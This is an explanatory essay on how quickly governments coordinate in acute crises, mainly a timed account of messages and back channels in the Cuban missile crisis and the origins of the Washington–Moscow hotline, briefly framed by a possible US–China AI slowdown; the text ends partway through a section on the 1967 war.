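# How Fast States Coordinate in an Acute Crisis

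## What is being timed, and where the time goes

When missiles appear near a border, a bank panic crosses an ocean or a new virus spreads, independent governments sometimes have only days or weeks to exchange messages, agree on terms, do what they promised and check whether the others did the same. These steps have taken hours in some crises and years in others.

How fast states can coordinate now also matters for artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect a takeoff window, the period between AI automating most AI research and AI far surpassing human experts. If the United States and China wanted a slowdown (a limit on the speed of frontier AI development), they would have to complete every step of agreeing on it and checking each other's compliance before that window closed.

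### Crises and coordination

An acute crisis is a sudden threat in which leaders believe that a delay of days or weeks will cause serious harm. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis by threat, short time and surprise. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project, which political scientists founded in 1975 to catalogue crises between states, does not require surprise. Its codebook, by Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, requires that a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. The definition used here is narrower in timing, since a finite time can be longer than weeks, but it covers more subjects, since the ICB's military condition excludes bank panics and epidemics.

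Interstate coordination means that two or more governments, none of which can give the others orders, change what they do on the understanding that the others will do their part. They may be trying to stop an escalation, as Washington and Moscow were in the Cuban missile crisis, or supplying money or goods, such as dollars in the 2008 financial crisis or vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic. They may also be acting jointly against a third party, as many governments did in the weeks after September 11, 2001, or restraining themselves, as they do under arms agreements and would in an AI slowdown.

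Speed in one of these tasks is weak evidence about speed in another. A central bank knows at once when it has received dollars, but a government whose rival has promised to stop building something has to check that the work has stopped, often in places it has no right to inspect. Calling off an attack may need only one leader's order, while a lasting limit on an industry may need a new law and inspectors in each country.

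### The stages and the four times

Between the trigger (the event or discovery that sets off the crisis) and a result that other governments can rely on, up to seven things have to happen:

1. Noticing. Somebody detects the danger and convinces the people at the top that it is real.
2. Reaching the other side. A message travels through a channel, meaning any route by which one government's message reaches another's decision-makers.
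3. Deciding at home. Each government works out what it wants and what it would accept.
4. Bargaining. The governments look for terms that all of them can live with.
5. Obtaining legal authority. A legislature votes the money, changes the law or approves the treaty. A government with standing authority, legal power that it already held before the crisis, can skip this.
6. Carrying out. Ships turn around, money moves, factories stop.
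7. Checking, or verification. Each side finds out whether the other is doing what it agreed to do.

Real crises are less orderly than the list. Governments decide, bargain, and then decide again at home, and some crises end without legislation or inspections. In every case, total time is the sum of the stages that must follow one another, counting only the longest of any that run in parallel. If one cabinet deliberates for three days while the other takes five, this stage takes five days, and a quicker decision by the first cabinet would save no time.

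Four times describe each case, all measured in days from the trigger. The time to first contact ends when a message about the danger reaches the other government's decision-makers. The time to agreed terms ends when the parties accept the same terms, whether or not they are written down. The time to action in effect ends when the promised action is under way, which may be long after the announcement. The time to checked compliance ends when the parties have evidence, beyond each other's word, that the promise is being kept. The difference between any two of these times shows how long the case took to get from one stage to the other.

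Here is an invented example. Countries A and B discover that a chemical both of them manufacture is far more dangerous than anyone thought, and they want to stop production together. Noticing takes 2 days. The first message goes through embassies and takes 12 hours. The two cabinets deliberate at the same time, for 3 and 5 days. Bargaining takes 6 days. A's legislature then needs 120 days to pass the necessary law and B's needs 30; meanwhile the two countries spend 40 days training inspectors, who must be ready before the ban begins. Shutting the plants takes 10 days and the first round of inspections 20. In days, the total is

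2 + 0.5 + max(3, 5) + 6 + max(120, 30, 40) + 10 + 20 = 163.5.

Suppose A and B had made one of two preparations. The first is a hotline, a permanent, dedicated link between two governments, which cuts the time for the first message to ten minutes. The second is standing authority for both to close the plants.

| Invented example: days from the trigger to | No preparation | With a hotline | With standing authority |
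|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Agreed terms | 13.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Action in effect | 143.5 | 143.0 | 63.5 |
| Checked compliance | 163.5 | 163.0 | 83.5 |

The hotline saves about 0.3 percent of the total. Even if it also took 12 hours off each of four later messages during the bargaining, the saving would come to only two and a half days. Standing authority removes a stage of 120 days, yet it saves only 80, because training the inspectors now sets the pace. (That work had cost nothing before, since it was finished long before A's legislature was.)

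Messages matter far more when the task is to stop an escalation. If A and B only had to call off an air strike, and each could decide within six hours, the 12-hour message would be the longest step. Misreading is also most likely in the opening hours. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) divides the start of a crisis into a trigger, a response and a counter-response. It finds some indication that these early moves are the most prone to escalate, because neither side yet knows how the other will read its actions or where the other's red lines are. Two governments can make all three moves before they exchange any useful messages.

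### Where the clock starts

All four times depend on the date of the trigger, which is often open to argument. ICB coders use the day on which leaders perceived the threat, which they take from diaries, memoirs and speeches. In one of the codebook's examples, the United States entered a crisis on September 16, 1970, when intelligence reports described the construction of a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba. Counting from the report leaves out the time the United States took to notice the construction, which an analyst would include by counting from the first building work.

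The choice of starting point affects the early times most. In the invented example, starting the clock when A and B notice the danger shortens every figure by two days, which is four-fifths of the time to first contact but only about one percent of the time to checked compliance. A claim that two governments were in touch "within hours" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows when the count began.

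Some crises also have pauses. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) traces the sequence of events in 475 ICB crises and finds rounds of fighting and bargaining with breaks between them. It cautions that combatants and researchers both help define where a crisis starts and ends. The same negotiation can look faster when timed from the latest flare-up than from the first. The safest practice is to set the rule for the starting date before looking at the result, and to give two figures where two dates are defensible.

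### What the crisis data can say

A base rate for crises should come from pairs of countries already in trouble. Most pairs are at peace most of the time, and IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, an essay from a University of California institute that studies conflict, argues that a comparison with all pairs makes almost any warning look hysterical. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project's data are the natural source for pairs in trouble. The current release, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, or roughly five a year, with 1,131 crisis actors, meaning states whose leaders perceived all three of the project's conditions. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) surveys the patterns across the whole collection.

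Two of the project's measures concern speed. Response time is the number of days between a state's perception of the trigger and its "major response", the one action that best captures the thrust of its behavior. The day of the trigger counts as day 1, so a same-day response scores 1. If coders cannot find the date of the decision, they enter the date the state carried it out, so the measure sometimes includes the time taken to act on the decision. The codebook gives no typical response time; a median would have to be calculated from the data file. It would be a poor guide to coordination, since a major response is usually something one state does alone, and often to the other. In the 1963–64 crisis between Dahomey and Niger, for example, Dahomey's major response was to close the road and rail links to its landlocked neighbor.

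There is better data on how long crises last. Brecher and Wilkenfeld count the days from when the first state perceives itself in crisis to when the last one perceives that the crisis is over. Chiba and Johnson (2019), in *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, examined 255 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which at least two states confronted each other. These crises lasted from 2 to 1,462 days (four years), with a median of 70. A minority of very long crises raises the mean to about 146.

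Seventy days is a rough guide to how long states stay under threat, not the typical time to an agreement. Any coordination happened at some point within that period. The ICB's list of endings includes formal agreements and tacit understandings, but also terms that one side imposed on the other and crises that faded. Even where there was a deal, leaders may have gone on feeling threatened for weeks after it.

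Chiba and Johnson mainly studied what makes crises longer, and their findings are relevant to the bargaining stage. In 54 of the 255 crises, states formed a military coalition, a group that threatens to use force together. Partners have to bargain with each other before or while they bargain with the adversary, and the adversary has to work out what several governments want and how they will combine those aims into one position. In the crisis that began in 1958 over the Soviet demand to demilitarize West Berlin, the Western powers needed several rounds of talks to produce a reply. After allowing for the possibility that coalitions form in crises that would have been long (or short) anyway, Chiba and Johnson estimate that a coalition adds about 284 days, nearly twice the average length of all the crises in their sample. Because this estimate comes from a statistical model, its direction is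 more trustworthy than its size. Douglass and colleagues found something similar: of all the behaviors in their data, the formation of a new military alliance was the strongest sign that a crisis was far from over. But they measured time in sentences of a written case history, with a median of 13 per crisis, so their data show the order of events but not how many days passed.

The data on the four times have large gaps. The 2003 codebook has no variable for the date of first contact, the date of agreement or the date of any check on compliance, and it does not separate out the time a government spent obtaining legal authority. It does record the rank of the person who handled a state's communications, and it identifies cases with no communications, such as Israel and Libya in 1973, after the Libyan airliner crisis. The missing dates and durations have to come from case histories, one crisis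 at a time.

Whole kinds of crisis are missing too. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) fills part of the gap with 86 "near crises" between 1918 and 2015, in which leaders perceived a threat and a finite time to respond but no heightened chance of fighting. Despite the lower danger of war, these did not reliably end quickly. One between the United States and China in November 1959, over the kidnapping of an American embassy employee, ended within a day, while a British–Irish border dispute ran from 1971 to 1998. The added cases still cover only threats from another state, so pandemics are left out.

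### Why the famous cases mislead

Because the datasets contain so little, most arguments about how fast states can coordinate rest on a few well-known successes. These cases are skewed toward speed, because an agreement reached after the war has started or the banks have failed is not remembered as crisis coordination, however sensible its terms.

A second invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the time needed to reach agreement in a hundred crises is spread evenly between 0 and 60 days, and disaster strikes on day 20 in all of them. About a third reach agreement before then, taking 10 days on average. The average for all hundred would have been 30 days, so someone who studied only the successes would conclude that governments are three times as fast as they are.

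The same filter also distorts explanations. If the leaders in a famous success used a secret go-between, the go-between gets the credit, but it is hard to know whether that credit is deserved without knowing how many failures had one too. Chiba and Johnson mention the July Crisis of 1914 as a crisis of the same general kind as those that ended peacefully. It ended in war, although diplomats exchanged many messages that month.

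Selection also occurs before the first message. A state that starts a crisis has usually weighed its opponent's visible strength and decided to go ahead, as Beardsley and colleagues note, so the crises that happen are not a random sample of those that could have. Iakhnis and James point out that the main ICB dataset holds only disputes that had already escalated into crises. Disputes that officials settled by telephone on the first afternoon never enter it, which would make its durations too long as a measure of what governments can do. This error probably runs in the opposite direction from the one caused by fame, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

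A fast success is still good evidence that governments can coordinate that quickly, at least on that task and with the channels and legal powers those governments had. Estimating how likely other governments are to match that speed also requires data on the slow cases and the failures.

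## Messages and back channels in the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous case of states coordinating quickly and successfully. Officials recorded the hour on many of their cables, so historians can see what took up much of the time.

In the late summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began building nuclear missile sites in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on October 14, and President John F. Kennedy learned of the photographs at 8:45 a.m. on October 16. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly agreed to remove the missiles. Popular histories call the period from October 16 to October 28 the thirteen days. The two governments then needed more than three weeks to carry out the bargain, check it and settle what it covered. The dates below come from the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*,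 a digest of its official record of the crisis.

| Cuban missile crisis | Date | Days from Kennedy's briefing | Days from the U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | October 22 | 6.4 | about 8 |
| Agreed terms | October 28 | 12 | 14 |
| Action in effect (missiles start to leave Cuba) | November 6–7 | 21–22 | 23–24 |
| Checked compliance (missiles only, at sea) | about November 8 | 23 | 25 |
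| Terms on Soviet bombers; blockade ends | November 20 | 35 | 37 |

Khrushchev announced on October 28 that he had already ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles. If that order counts as action in effect, the date for action is day 12.

### A week without a message

Neither government sent the other a message about the missiles for more than half of the time between their discovery and the agreement on terms. Kennedy spent that period in secret meetings with a small group of advisers, which he later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm.

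The group at first leaned toward an attack. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) a general feeling that an air strike "could be the only course". That was still the leading option on the evening of October 17. On October 18 the advisers began to seriously consider a naval blockade, which would stop further weapons from reaching Cuba without killing anyone at the missile sites. According to Chang and Kornbluh's (1998) hour-by-hour chronology, the ExComm then split into working groups, one for each option. The groups swapped papers on October 19 and criticized each other's plans, and supporters of the air strike began to change sides. President Kennedy chose the blockade on October 20 and confirmed it the next morning. Soon afterwards the general who would have commanded the air strike told him that several hundred sorties could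 guarantee the destruction of only 90 percent of the missiles.

On October 17 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued against warning Moscow because it would give the Soviets time to make the missiles operational. The next day Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, met Kennedy at the White House for two hours and assured him that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive. Kennedy did not tell him about the photographs. Because Kennedy could have raised the missiles with Gromyko in person on day 2, better communications would not have led to earlier first contact about them.

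### The exchange by the clock

At 6 p.m. on October 22, American diplomats in Washington and Moscow delivered a letter from Kennedy demanding the removal of the missiles. An hour later he announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade implies a state of war. The sequence below combines Chang and Kornbluh's chronology with the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States* that contains the cables. All times are Washington time, which was seven hours behind Moscow until American clocks changed on October 28.

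| Washington time | Message |
|---|---|
| October 22, 6 p.m. | Kennedy's first letter delivered in both capitals |
| October 23, morning | Khrushchev's reply handed to the American ambassador; the Soviet news agency TASS sends out a public statement |
| October 23, 6:51 p.m. | Kennedy cables a request that Soviet ships respect the quarantine |
| October 24, 9:24 p.m. | Khrushchev's refusal reaches the State Department; Kennedy hears it at 10:52 p.m. |
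| October 25, 1:45 a.m. | Kennedy cables his answer |
| October 26, 9:43 a.m. | Khrushchev's long private letter reaches the American embassy in Moscow |
| October 26, 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. | The same letter reaches the State Department, in sections |
| October 27, 10 a.m. | Khrushchev's second letter goes to the embassy and out on Moscow radio |
| October 27, 8:05 p.m. | Kennedy cables a reply, and releases it to the press |
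| October 28, morning | Khrushchev accepts over Moscow radio |
| October 28, 4:35 p.m. | The White House releases Kennedy's answer; the cable follows at 5:03 p.m. |

A messenger brought the Russian text of Khrushchev's October 26 letter to the U.S. embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time. The first section of the embassy's translation reached the State Department 8 hours and 17 minutes later, and the last section arrived 11 hours and 17 minutes after delivery. The White House had the letter by 9:15 p.m. Washington time, 15 minutes after the last section arrived, according to the heading on the copy in Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). These cable times resolve the disagreement among popular accounts, which put the delay at six hours, twelve hours, or anything from six to thirteen.

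The embassy's cable is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, so translating the letter and preparing the message took roughly the first two and a quarter hours. The first part reached Washington six hours later, and the remaining sections arrived over the next three hours. The published notes do not show how much of those nine hours was spent on coding, queueing and transmission. The delay was not caused by the commercial telegraph company that Soviet diplomats in Washington reportedly had to use for their coded cables, because those cables were going to Moscow.

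The different figures for how long Khrushchev's letter took to arrive probably come from different ways of counting. Six hours is the gap between the time on the cable and the arrival of its first section. Assuming that Washington was eight hours behind Moscow gives Chang and Kornbluh's figure of "some twelve hours". The same mistake would explain why they put the October 27 radio broadcast at 9 a.m., when the State Department's volume implies 10. No pair of recorded times gives thirteen hours. Khrushchev sent the letter in the afternoon, Moscow time, although *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a now-retired State Department overview, puts it in the middle of the night.

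The letter of October 27 reached the White House in about an hour, compared with more than eleven hours for the private letter of the day before. Moscow radio began reading the new letter aloud just as a messenger delivered the Russian text, and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American agency that monitored foreign radio, had the full text on a White House ticker at 11:03 a.m.

Kennedy's reply left Washington at 8:05 p.m. that evening (3:05 a.m. in Moscow). The printed cable shows no time of receipt, but any delay in delivery mattered less because the State Department had also given the text to the Soviet embassy and the newspapers.

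### What the delay did

The ExComm met at 10 a.m. on October 26, seventeen minutes after the embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's offer, but nobody in the room knew about it. Kennedy told his advisers that the missiles would leave Cuba only if the United States invaded or traded something for them, and they discussed adding fuel to the list of banned cargoes. Later that day he told Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that there were hints of a deal but they were too unofficial to rely on.

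The offer in the letter was loosely worded. Khrushchev wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the need for Soviet military specialists there would disappear. Thirteen hours after the last section arrived, and before Kennedy had answered, Khrushchev broadcast a second letter over the radio. He now also wanted the United States to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

The Americans spent much of October 27 trying to understand why there were two offers. McNamara asked his colleagues to check which of Khrushchev's recent messages had come first. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wondered whether hard-liners in Moscow had overruled the author of the private letter. Intelligence analysts thought it more likely that Soviet leaders had come to expect an early American attack and wanted a public proposal that would make an attack politically damaging. Kennedy complained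 that the Russians were making proposals so quickly that the proposals provided cover for continued work on the missile sites.

By the end of the crisis, both leaders relied on broadcasts to get around slow cables. The CIA's *Message from Moscow* explains that the Soviets sent their October 28 acceptance through diplomatic channels and also read it over the radio, hoping that it would reach Kennedy sooner. The broadcast did reach him first, and he replied to it, noting in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he had not yet received the official text.

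A broadcast was public, however, and on October 27 this limited Kennedy's options. While the ExComm was still reading the text, the Turkish government issued a press statement calling the proposed exchange inconceivable. Kennedy observed that he had now lost the chance to raise the subject with the Turks in private.

On at least one occasion, ship movements revealed a Soviet decision before any letter did. Khrushchev's refusal to respect the quarantine reached Washington on the evening of October 24, but Soviet ships had started turning around that morning. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), an article on a blog about declassified documents, notes that Khrushchev had ordered them back before he sent the letter, and that they were more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line when they turned. That morning, the ExComm believed two of them were within a few miles of the line. The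 most frightening hour of the naval confrontation therefore resulted from poor information about the ships' positions, which letters sent at that speed could not have corrected in time.

### The back channels

A back channel is an unofficial or secret route that governments use alongside formal diplomacy. Three connected Washington and Moscow in 1962, and the United Nations provided a fourth, more open route.

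Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as a journalist, had carried private messages between Robert Kennedy and Moscow since 1961. Before the crisis he had helped pass on Soviet assurances that the weapons in Cuba were defensive. When the photographs that began the crisis showed otherwise, the Americans had little reason to believe anything that came through him.

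The second route began on October 26, when Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station, invited John Scali of ABC News to an urgent lunch. Feklisov worked under the name Fomin, which the American documents use. He asked whether the State Department would be interested in a settlement in which the Soviets dismantled the bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro promised never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States promised not to invade. Scali took this to the State Department and returned by about 7:40 that evening with a reply from Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that the United States saw real possibilities in the idea and that time was very short. Feklisov asked several times whether the message came from high up.

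The exchange took only about seven hours from question to answer, and American officials assumed that the Kremlin was behind it. Chang and Kornbluh report that, according to later information from Soviet sources, Moscow had not authorized Feklisov's proposal. The cable times support this. Khrushchev's letter had reached the American embassy in Moscow more than three hours before the 1 p.m. lunch, so the conversation cannot have prompted the letter.

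Scali's report affected how the Americans read the letter. At 10 p.m. the ExComm had two Soviet specialists compare the texts, and the clear terms in the report seemed to spell out what Khrushchev had only suggested. When Kennedy replied on October 27, he wrote as if Khrushchev's letter had offered to remove the weapons under United Nations supervision. The letter of October 26 contains no such offer, though the radio letter of October 27 proposed something close to it. Feklisov's intervention probably made Washington more confident than the evidence justified, though this mistake happened to help.

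Robert Kennedy's meetings with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, carried real authority, at least on the American side. The president suggested the first meeting, held on the evening of October 23, although his brother told Dobrynin that he was acting without instructions. The meeting achieved little. Dobrynin said that as far as he knew there were no missiles in Cuba, and he was probably sincere, since his government had never told him about them.

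Dobrynin later described another meeting, on the night of October 26, at which Robert Kennedy left the room to telephone the president and returned to say that the president would look favorably at the question of Turkey. If that happened, a fast back channel may have prompted Khrushchev's demand the next day that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The State Department's summary, however, reports finding no first-hand record of the meeting, and Khrushchev had other sources for the idea. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed the same trade in his column on October 25, and many readers took it for a signal from the administration.

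The most important meeting took place at 7:45 p.m. on October 27, half an hour after Robert Kennedy telephoned Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin to arrange it. Kennedy told him that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles, or it would remove them itself. The ambassador relayed Kennedy's warning that the American military wanted to return fire in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962).

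U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, could write to both leaders without anyone's permission. At 2 p.m. on October 24, at the request of more than forty nonaligned states, he asked them to suspend arms shipments and the quarantine for two to three weeks. Khrushchev agreed the next day. Kennedy replied politely but did not commit himself, because work on the missiles already in Cuba would have continued during the pause. The Americans then asked U Thant to propose something narrower, and at 2:26 p.m. on October 25 he appealed to both sides to keep their ships apart for a few days. Both agreed. Khrushchev could now hold his ships back at the request of the United Nations, which was easier than obeying the American navy. As Kennedy told Macmillan, the concession was small, since hardly any Soviet ships were left in the area.

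At 4:30 p.m. on October 26, before any of Khrushchev's letter had reached Washington, U Thant again urged American diplomats to consider a promise not to attack Cuba in exchange for the dismantling of the Soviet bases. The same bargain reached the Americans by three routes within a few hours, so it would probably have come up even if one of them had been closed.

### The missiles in Turkey

The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey were the one issue that needed a back channel. Kennedy had wanted to remove them for more than a year because they were obsolete. He told the ExComm on October 27 that the United States would be in a bad position if it seemed to be attacking Cuba to keep useless missiles in Turkey.

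Kennedy's advisers worried about how the allies would react to a trade. The Jupiters were part of the defenses of NATO, the Western military alliance, and the American ambassador in Ankara had warned that Turkish officials would "deeply resent" a trade. Bundy said that the United States could not appear to sell out an ally to protect itself. American diplomats told U Thant on October 27 that any negotiation over the Turkish base would involve every NATO member and take a long time, while the missiles in Cuba had to be removed at once. A secret assurance avoided the kind of delay that Chiba and Johnson found in coalitions.

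After the long ExComm meeting that afternoon, the president kept back six people, including his brother, Rusk, McNamara and Bundy. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin that there could be no public or explicit deal over Turkey, but that the Jupiters would go once the crisis was over. The group agreed, and most of the ExComm knew nothing about it.

The secrecy extended to Robert Kennedy's own record of his conversation with Dobrynin. In his typed memorandum for Rusk, Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin no exchange was possible, and a sentence about matters being resolved within four or five months is crossed out. He confirmed the assurance about the Jupiter missiles years later, in *Thirteen Days*. The missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

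The oral assurance about Turkey may also have saved a day. Kennedy had predicted that if his reply did not mention Turkey, Khrushchev would write back insisting on it, and they would lose 24 hours while the Soviets made more missiles ready. Kennedy said nothing specific about Turkey in his published letter, but the oral assurance was delivered the same evening, so Khrushchev did not have to ask for it.

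It is hard to establish how much the private offer on the missiles in Turkey influenced Khrushchev's decision. He was also weighing a public promise not to invade Cuba and a threat of attack within a day or so, and it is unclear from the American records whether Dobrynin's report reached him before he made up his mind. Kennedy did not rely completely on the offer. According to a letter Rusk wrote in 1987, the president also had him dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, then at Columbia University, in which U Thant would propose removing the missiles from both Cuba and Turkey. Kennedy could then have accepted a United Nations proposal instead of a Soviet demand. Khrushchev's acceptance on October 28 made the plan unnecessary.

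### The weeks after October 28

Kennedy's letter of October 27 made the bargain conditional on checks by the United Nations. The inspectors would have to enter Cuba, but Castro had taken no part in the exchange and had already refused to admit them. In a televised speech on October 23, he had said that anyone coming to inspect Cuba "must come in battle array".

On October 26, American officials made a preliminary estimate that inspections in Cuba would require close to 500 people at ports, airfields and missile sites, with a report every two hours that all was well. None of these people went, and the Americans quickly lowered their demands. By October 31 they were asking for confirmation by any available means, including the Red Cross, neutral observers or aerial photographs, according to a message from a Soviet visitor to Washington that Dobrynin forwarded in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador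 to the USA A. Dobrynin* (1962).

Moscow sent Anastas Mikoyan, one of its most senior leaders, to Havana, where he talked with Castro and his colleagues from November 3 to 12 (Zubok 1995, *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*). Meanwhile, the two superpowers found a way to check the withdrawal that did not depend on Cuba. As Soviet ships carried the missiles away, American naval vessels came alongside and photographed the cargo. The Soviet negotiator reported on November 8 that all 42 missiles had left. The photographs were a reasonable check on the number of missiles leaving, but they could not rule out others hidden on the island. On November 15, Kennedy was still writing to Khrushchev about reports of weapons in caves.

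The other dispute came from the wording of the bargain. Kennedy had demanded an end to all weapons systems in Cuba "capable of offensive use", and Khrushchev had promised to remove the arms that Kennedy described as offensive, but neither had listed the weapons. In early November Kennedy insisted that the phrase covered the Soviet IL-28 bombers in Cuba. Khrushchev objected that this was a new demand. On November 12 he gave his "gentleman's word" that the bombers would go later, and on November 20 he agreed to remove them within about a month. The United States lifted the quarantine the same day.

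Agreeing on the bombers took about seventeen days, longer than the thirteen days it had taken to reach terms on the missiles, even though communications were now much better. American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in and around New York, and Robert Kennedy was still seeing Dobrynin. But neither side now expected an attack within hours. Vague terms had made a quick agreement possible in October, and the two sides had to spend part of November settling what those terms had left unclear.

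The American promise not to invade Cuba never became a formal document. John McCloy, one of the American negotiators, told the Soviets that a signed pledge would be a treaty and would need the Senate's consent. The written terms remained scattered across the leaders' letters. When someone in the Nixon administration later wanted to know exactly what the two governments had agreed, the answer had to be a set of extracts from those letters, which the State Department published as *You asked me for the precise language relating to our "understandings"*.

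### Would faster messages have ended it sooner?

Faster delivery of messages could have saved less time than the stories about slow cables suggest. The leaders exchanged four confidential letters from the evening of October 23 to October 26. If each took as long to arrive in full as the last one did, instant delivery would have saved about 45 hours, less than two of the twelve days it took to agree on terms. Some of those hours fell at night, when an earlier arrival might have changed nothing. Instant delivery would not have shortened the 6.4 days before first contact.

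Saving two days would still have mattered, because the worst day came near the end. On October 27, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, and the Joint Chiefs recommended a major air strike for October 29.

Faster transmission alone would barely have been enough to produce a settlement before Khrushchev's demand about Turkey. Kennedy sent his reply 34 hours and 22 minutes after Khrushchev's private letter was delivered. Transmission took a third of that time. The Americans spent the other 23 hours deciding what to say, and drafting the final version took only 45 minutes. If the letter had arrived instantly and the deliberations had taken just as long, Kennedy would have replied at 8:48 a.m. on October 27. Khrushchev's demand was broadcast at 10, and he had presumably approved it by 8:48. Kennedy would therefore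 also have had to decide faster, which is plausible, since he spent a good part of those 23 hours on the letter about Turkey.

A short factual message could correct some errors. On October 27, three days into the quarantine, George Ball of the State Department pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the zone extended, and Kennedy decided to have U Thant tell them. The ExComm also assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack on the U-2. Soviet and Cuban officials disclosed decades later that local Soviet commanders had made the decision themselves. Kennedy could telephone Macmillan as often as three times a day, but he had no such link to Khrushchev. On October 26 an ExComm planning group suggested direct communications between the two countries' command centers, and the governments set up a hotline the following year.

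The opposing view is that delay saved the peace by giving leaders time to think. The week of secret deliberation is good evidence that time mattered. If Kennedy had been forced to act on October 16 or 17, he would quite likely have ordered the air strike that most of his advisers then favored. He chose to wait again on October 27, when a missile battery shot down a U-2, although the ExComm had agreed four days earlier to destroy any battery that did so.

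Kennedy got the first week to deliberate by keeping his discovery of the missiles secret, and he got the extra day by declining to retaliate. Slow cables provided none of this time. The Americans did not know about Khrushchev's offer during the eight hours before the first section of his letter arrived, so they could not use those hours to consider it. Khrushchev did have longer to reconsider, and he used the time to ask for more. With a faster channel, both men could still have taken a day to answer.

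The time Kennedy gained through secrecy was running out. By October 21 several newspapers had pieced together most of the story, and he and McNamara had to telephone editors and publishers to ask them to hold it. On October 20 the CIA had estimated that sixteen missile launchers in Cuba were already operational.

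## Hotlines: how they work and when they go unanswered

The United States proposed a hotline to Moscow forty-five days after Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had suggested one to American officials in 1958 (Simon and Simon 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Both governments had also proposed versions at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, before the missile crisis, without reaching an agreement.

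According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), Washington proposed the hotline on December 12, 1962, Moscow accepted on April 5, 1963, the two sides signed on June 20, and the first test messages went out on August 30. The process took 261 days, with 114 spent waiting for a Soviet answer, 76 settling the details and 71 installing the equipment. Although both leaders had just been badly frightened and the technology was ordinary, setting up the hotline took nearly four times as long as the median crisis in Chiba and Johnson's sample. A government that starts negotiating a hotline when a crisis begins will probably get it too late.

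### The Washington–Moscow link

The Washington-Moscow hotline was set up as a teletype link, which sends typed text over a telegraph line. The famous red telephone never existed. The original proposal was for a telephone, but planners feared that a live conversation would lead to hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations. Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on a specialist blog, adds a technical reason: the voice encryption of the 1960s was too weak for talks between leaders.

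Under the US-Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the hotline's main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, which was needed because a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer with a plow each accidentally cut the cable. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated.

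A cipher machine combined each outgoing message with random characters from a paper tape. The receiving machine used an identical tape to reverse the process, and the operators then destroyed the tapes. Each government sent the tapes for its own messages by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which delivered them. A message that decoded into readable text had therefore almost certainly come from the expected sender. Because the machines were a Norwegian commercial model, which cost about $1,000, neither side had to reveal its secret methods.

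The teletype ran at 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's private letter of October 26, 1962, which was about 3,000 words long, would have taken about 45 minutes to send. It took eleven hours by embassy cable.

The main American terminal is in the Pentagon. According to Electrospaces, six two-person teams work eight-hour shifts there, each team led by an officer who can translate for the president. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that operators test the line every hour. At the satellite station in Maryland, staff also exchange written greetings with their Russian counterparts every day, according to *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant* (The Moscow Times, 2013).

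Upgrades were slow too. The governments agreed in September 1971 to add satellite circuits, but these did not begin working until January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps, and email followed in 2008. By then the leaders mostly telephoned each other without using the hotline.

### The June 1967 war

The hotline went unused for the first 24 days of its first serious test. On May 12, 1967, Moscow passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel considered an act of war. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged letters on May 27 and 28, but through ordinary diplomatic channels. Historians disagree about whether Moscow wanted peace or tension that month. Simon and Simon think the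 lack of hotline messages better fits the view that it wanted tension.

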